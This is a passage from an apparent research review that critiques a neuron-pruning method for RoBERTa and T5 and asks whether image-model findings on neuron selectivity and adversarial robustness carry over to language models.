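Pruning random neurons almost never helped, so the gains depend on which neurons the method removes. These gains are compatible with the finding that disturbing RoBERTa's skill neurons reduces accuracy, because Ali and colleagues look for a layer where removing influential neurons helps. In other layers, removal can make the model worse.

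Ali and colleagues present their method as working without labels, but choosing the layer and the share of neurons to remove requires them. Ranking the neurons does not, because the ranking uses whichever answer the model prefers, right or wrong. They choose the layer and share using the same ten examples, on which accuracy can take only 11 values. With 32 layers and eight shares from 5% to 40%, there are 256 combinations, so many must tie. The selected neurons may therefore not be the only ones whose removal would help, though the gains are still real because the figures in the table come from separate test data.

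It is also unclear whether the pruned neurons rely on shortcuts. If a model answers "yes" too often on BoolQ, pruning could raise its accuracy by making it answer "yes" less often, even if it gets no better at using the passages. Ali and colleagues could check this by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after pruning. They could also test the pruned models on data designed to expose shortcuts, such as HANS.

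The main pruning results come from ordinary test sets, so they don't show whether pruning protects a model from attacks. Since the method already works on SST-2, AdvSST2 would be a natural next test. If pruning raises accuracy more on AdvSST2 than on clean SST-2, some of the influential neurons probably make the model easier to fool. Making the model robust would then require removing those neurons' influence rather than keeping their activations stable.

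### From image units to skill neurons

These results are weak evidence about RoBERTa and T5, partly because skill neurons are found by a different procedure. Leavitt and Morcos adjusted all of a network's weights to make its units more selective. Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights frozen, and the researcher then picks out neurons that already predict the label. A model can have a few such neurons even if its average selectivity is low, so finding them is no reason to expect the robustness that Leavitt and Morcos got by raising the average.

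The selectivity index doesn't transfer well either. Its maximum is 1 only if activations are never negative, which is true of ReLU but not of RoBERTa's GELU. A GELU neuron with class means of 0.05 and −0.03 would have an index of 0.08 / 0.02 = 4. In T5, the index stays in range, but a rarely active neuron can have a high index and still predict the label little better than chance, as in the earlier example of a neuron that responds to only one positive review in twenty. T5's sparse activations could therefore make it look selective by this measure even if few of its neurons carried useful information.

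The attacks differ too, since Leavitt and Morcos's explanation concerns tiny changes to pixels and a text attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Random typos resemble natural corruptions, typos chosen to fool a model resemble gradient attacks, and handwritten adversarial sentences are closer to ImageNet-A. Selectivity had a different effect in each of the three image tests, so those tests don't support a single prediction for AdvGLUE, which mixes several kinds of example.

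The reasoning about random and coordinated changes should still apply. A neuron that combines weak evidence from many words could predict the right label despite random typos but the wrong one when an attacker chooses which words to change. A researcher could test this by changing the same number of words in each review, once at random and once with an attack, and comparing the neuron's accuracy on the two versions. If the neuron does much worse on the attacked version, its accuracy on noisy text doesn't reliably predict its accuracy under attack.

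Leavitt and Morcos's method could also work on language models with a different measure of selectivity. Predictivity is unsuitable as a training target because it counts right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't change smoothly with the weights. A researcher could instead use Zhao and colleagues' correlation between a neuron's activation and the label, which does change smoothly, and add it to the loss while training all of RoBERTa's weights. This could produce versions whose neurons are more or less predictive, and the researcher could attack each version directly. Measuring how many neurons keep their role in each version would show whether more predictive neurons are also more stable, and which of the two properties better predicts accuracy under attack.
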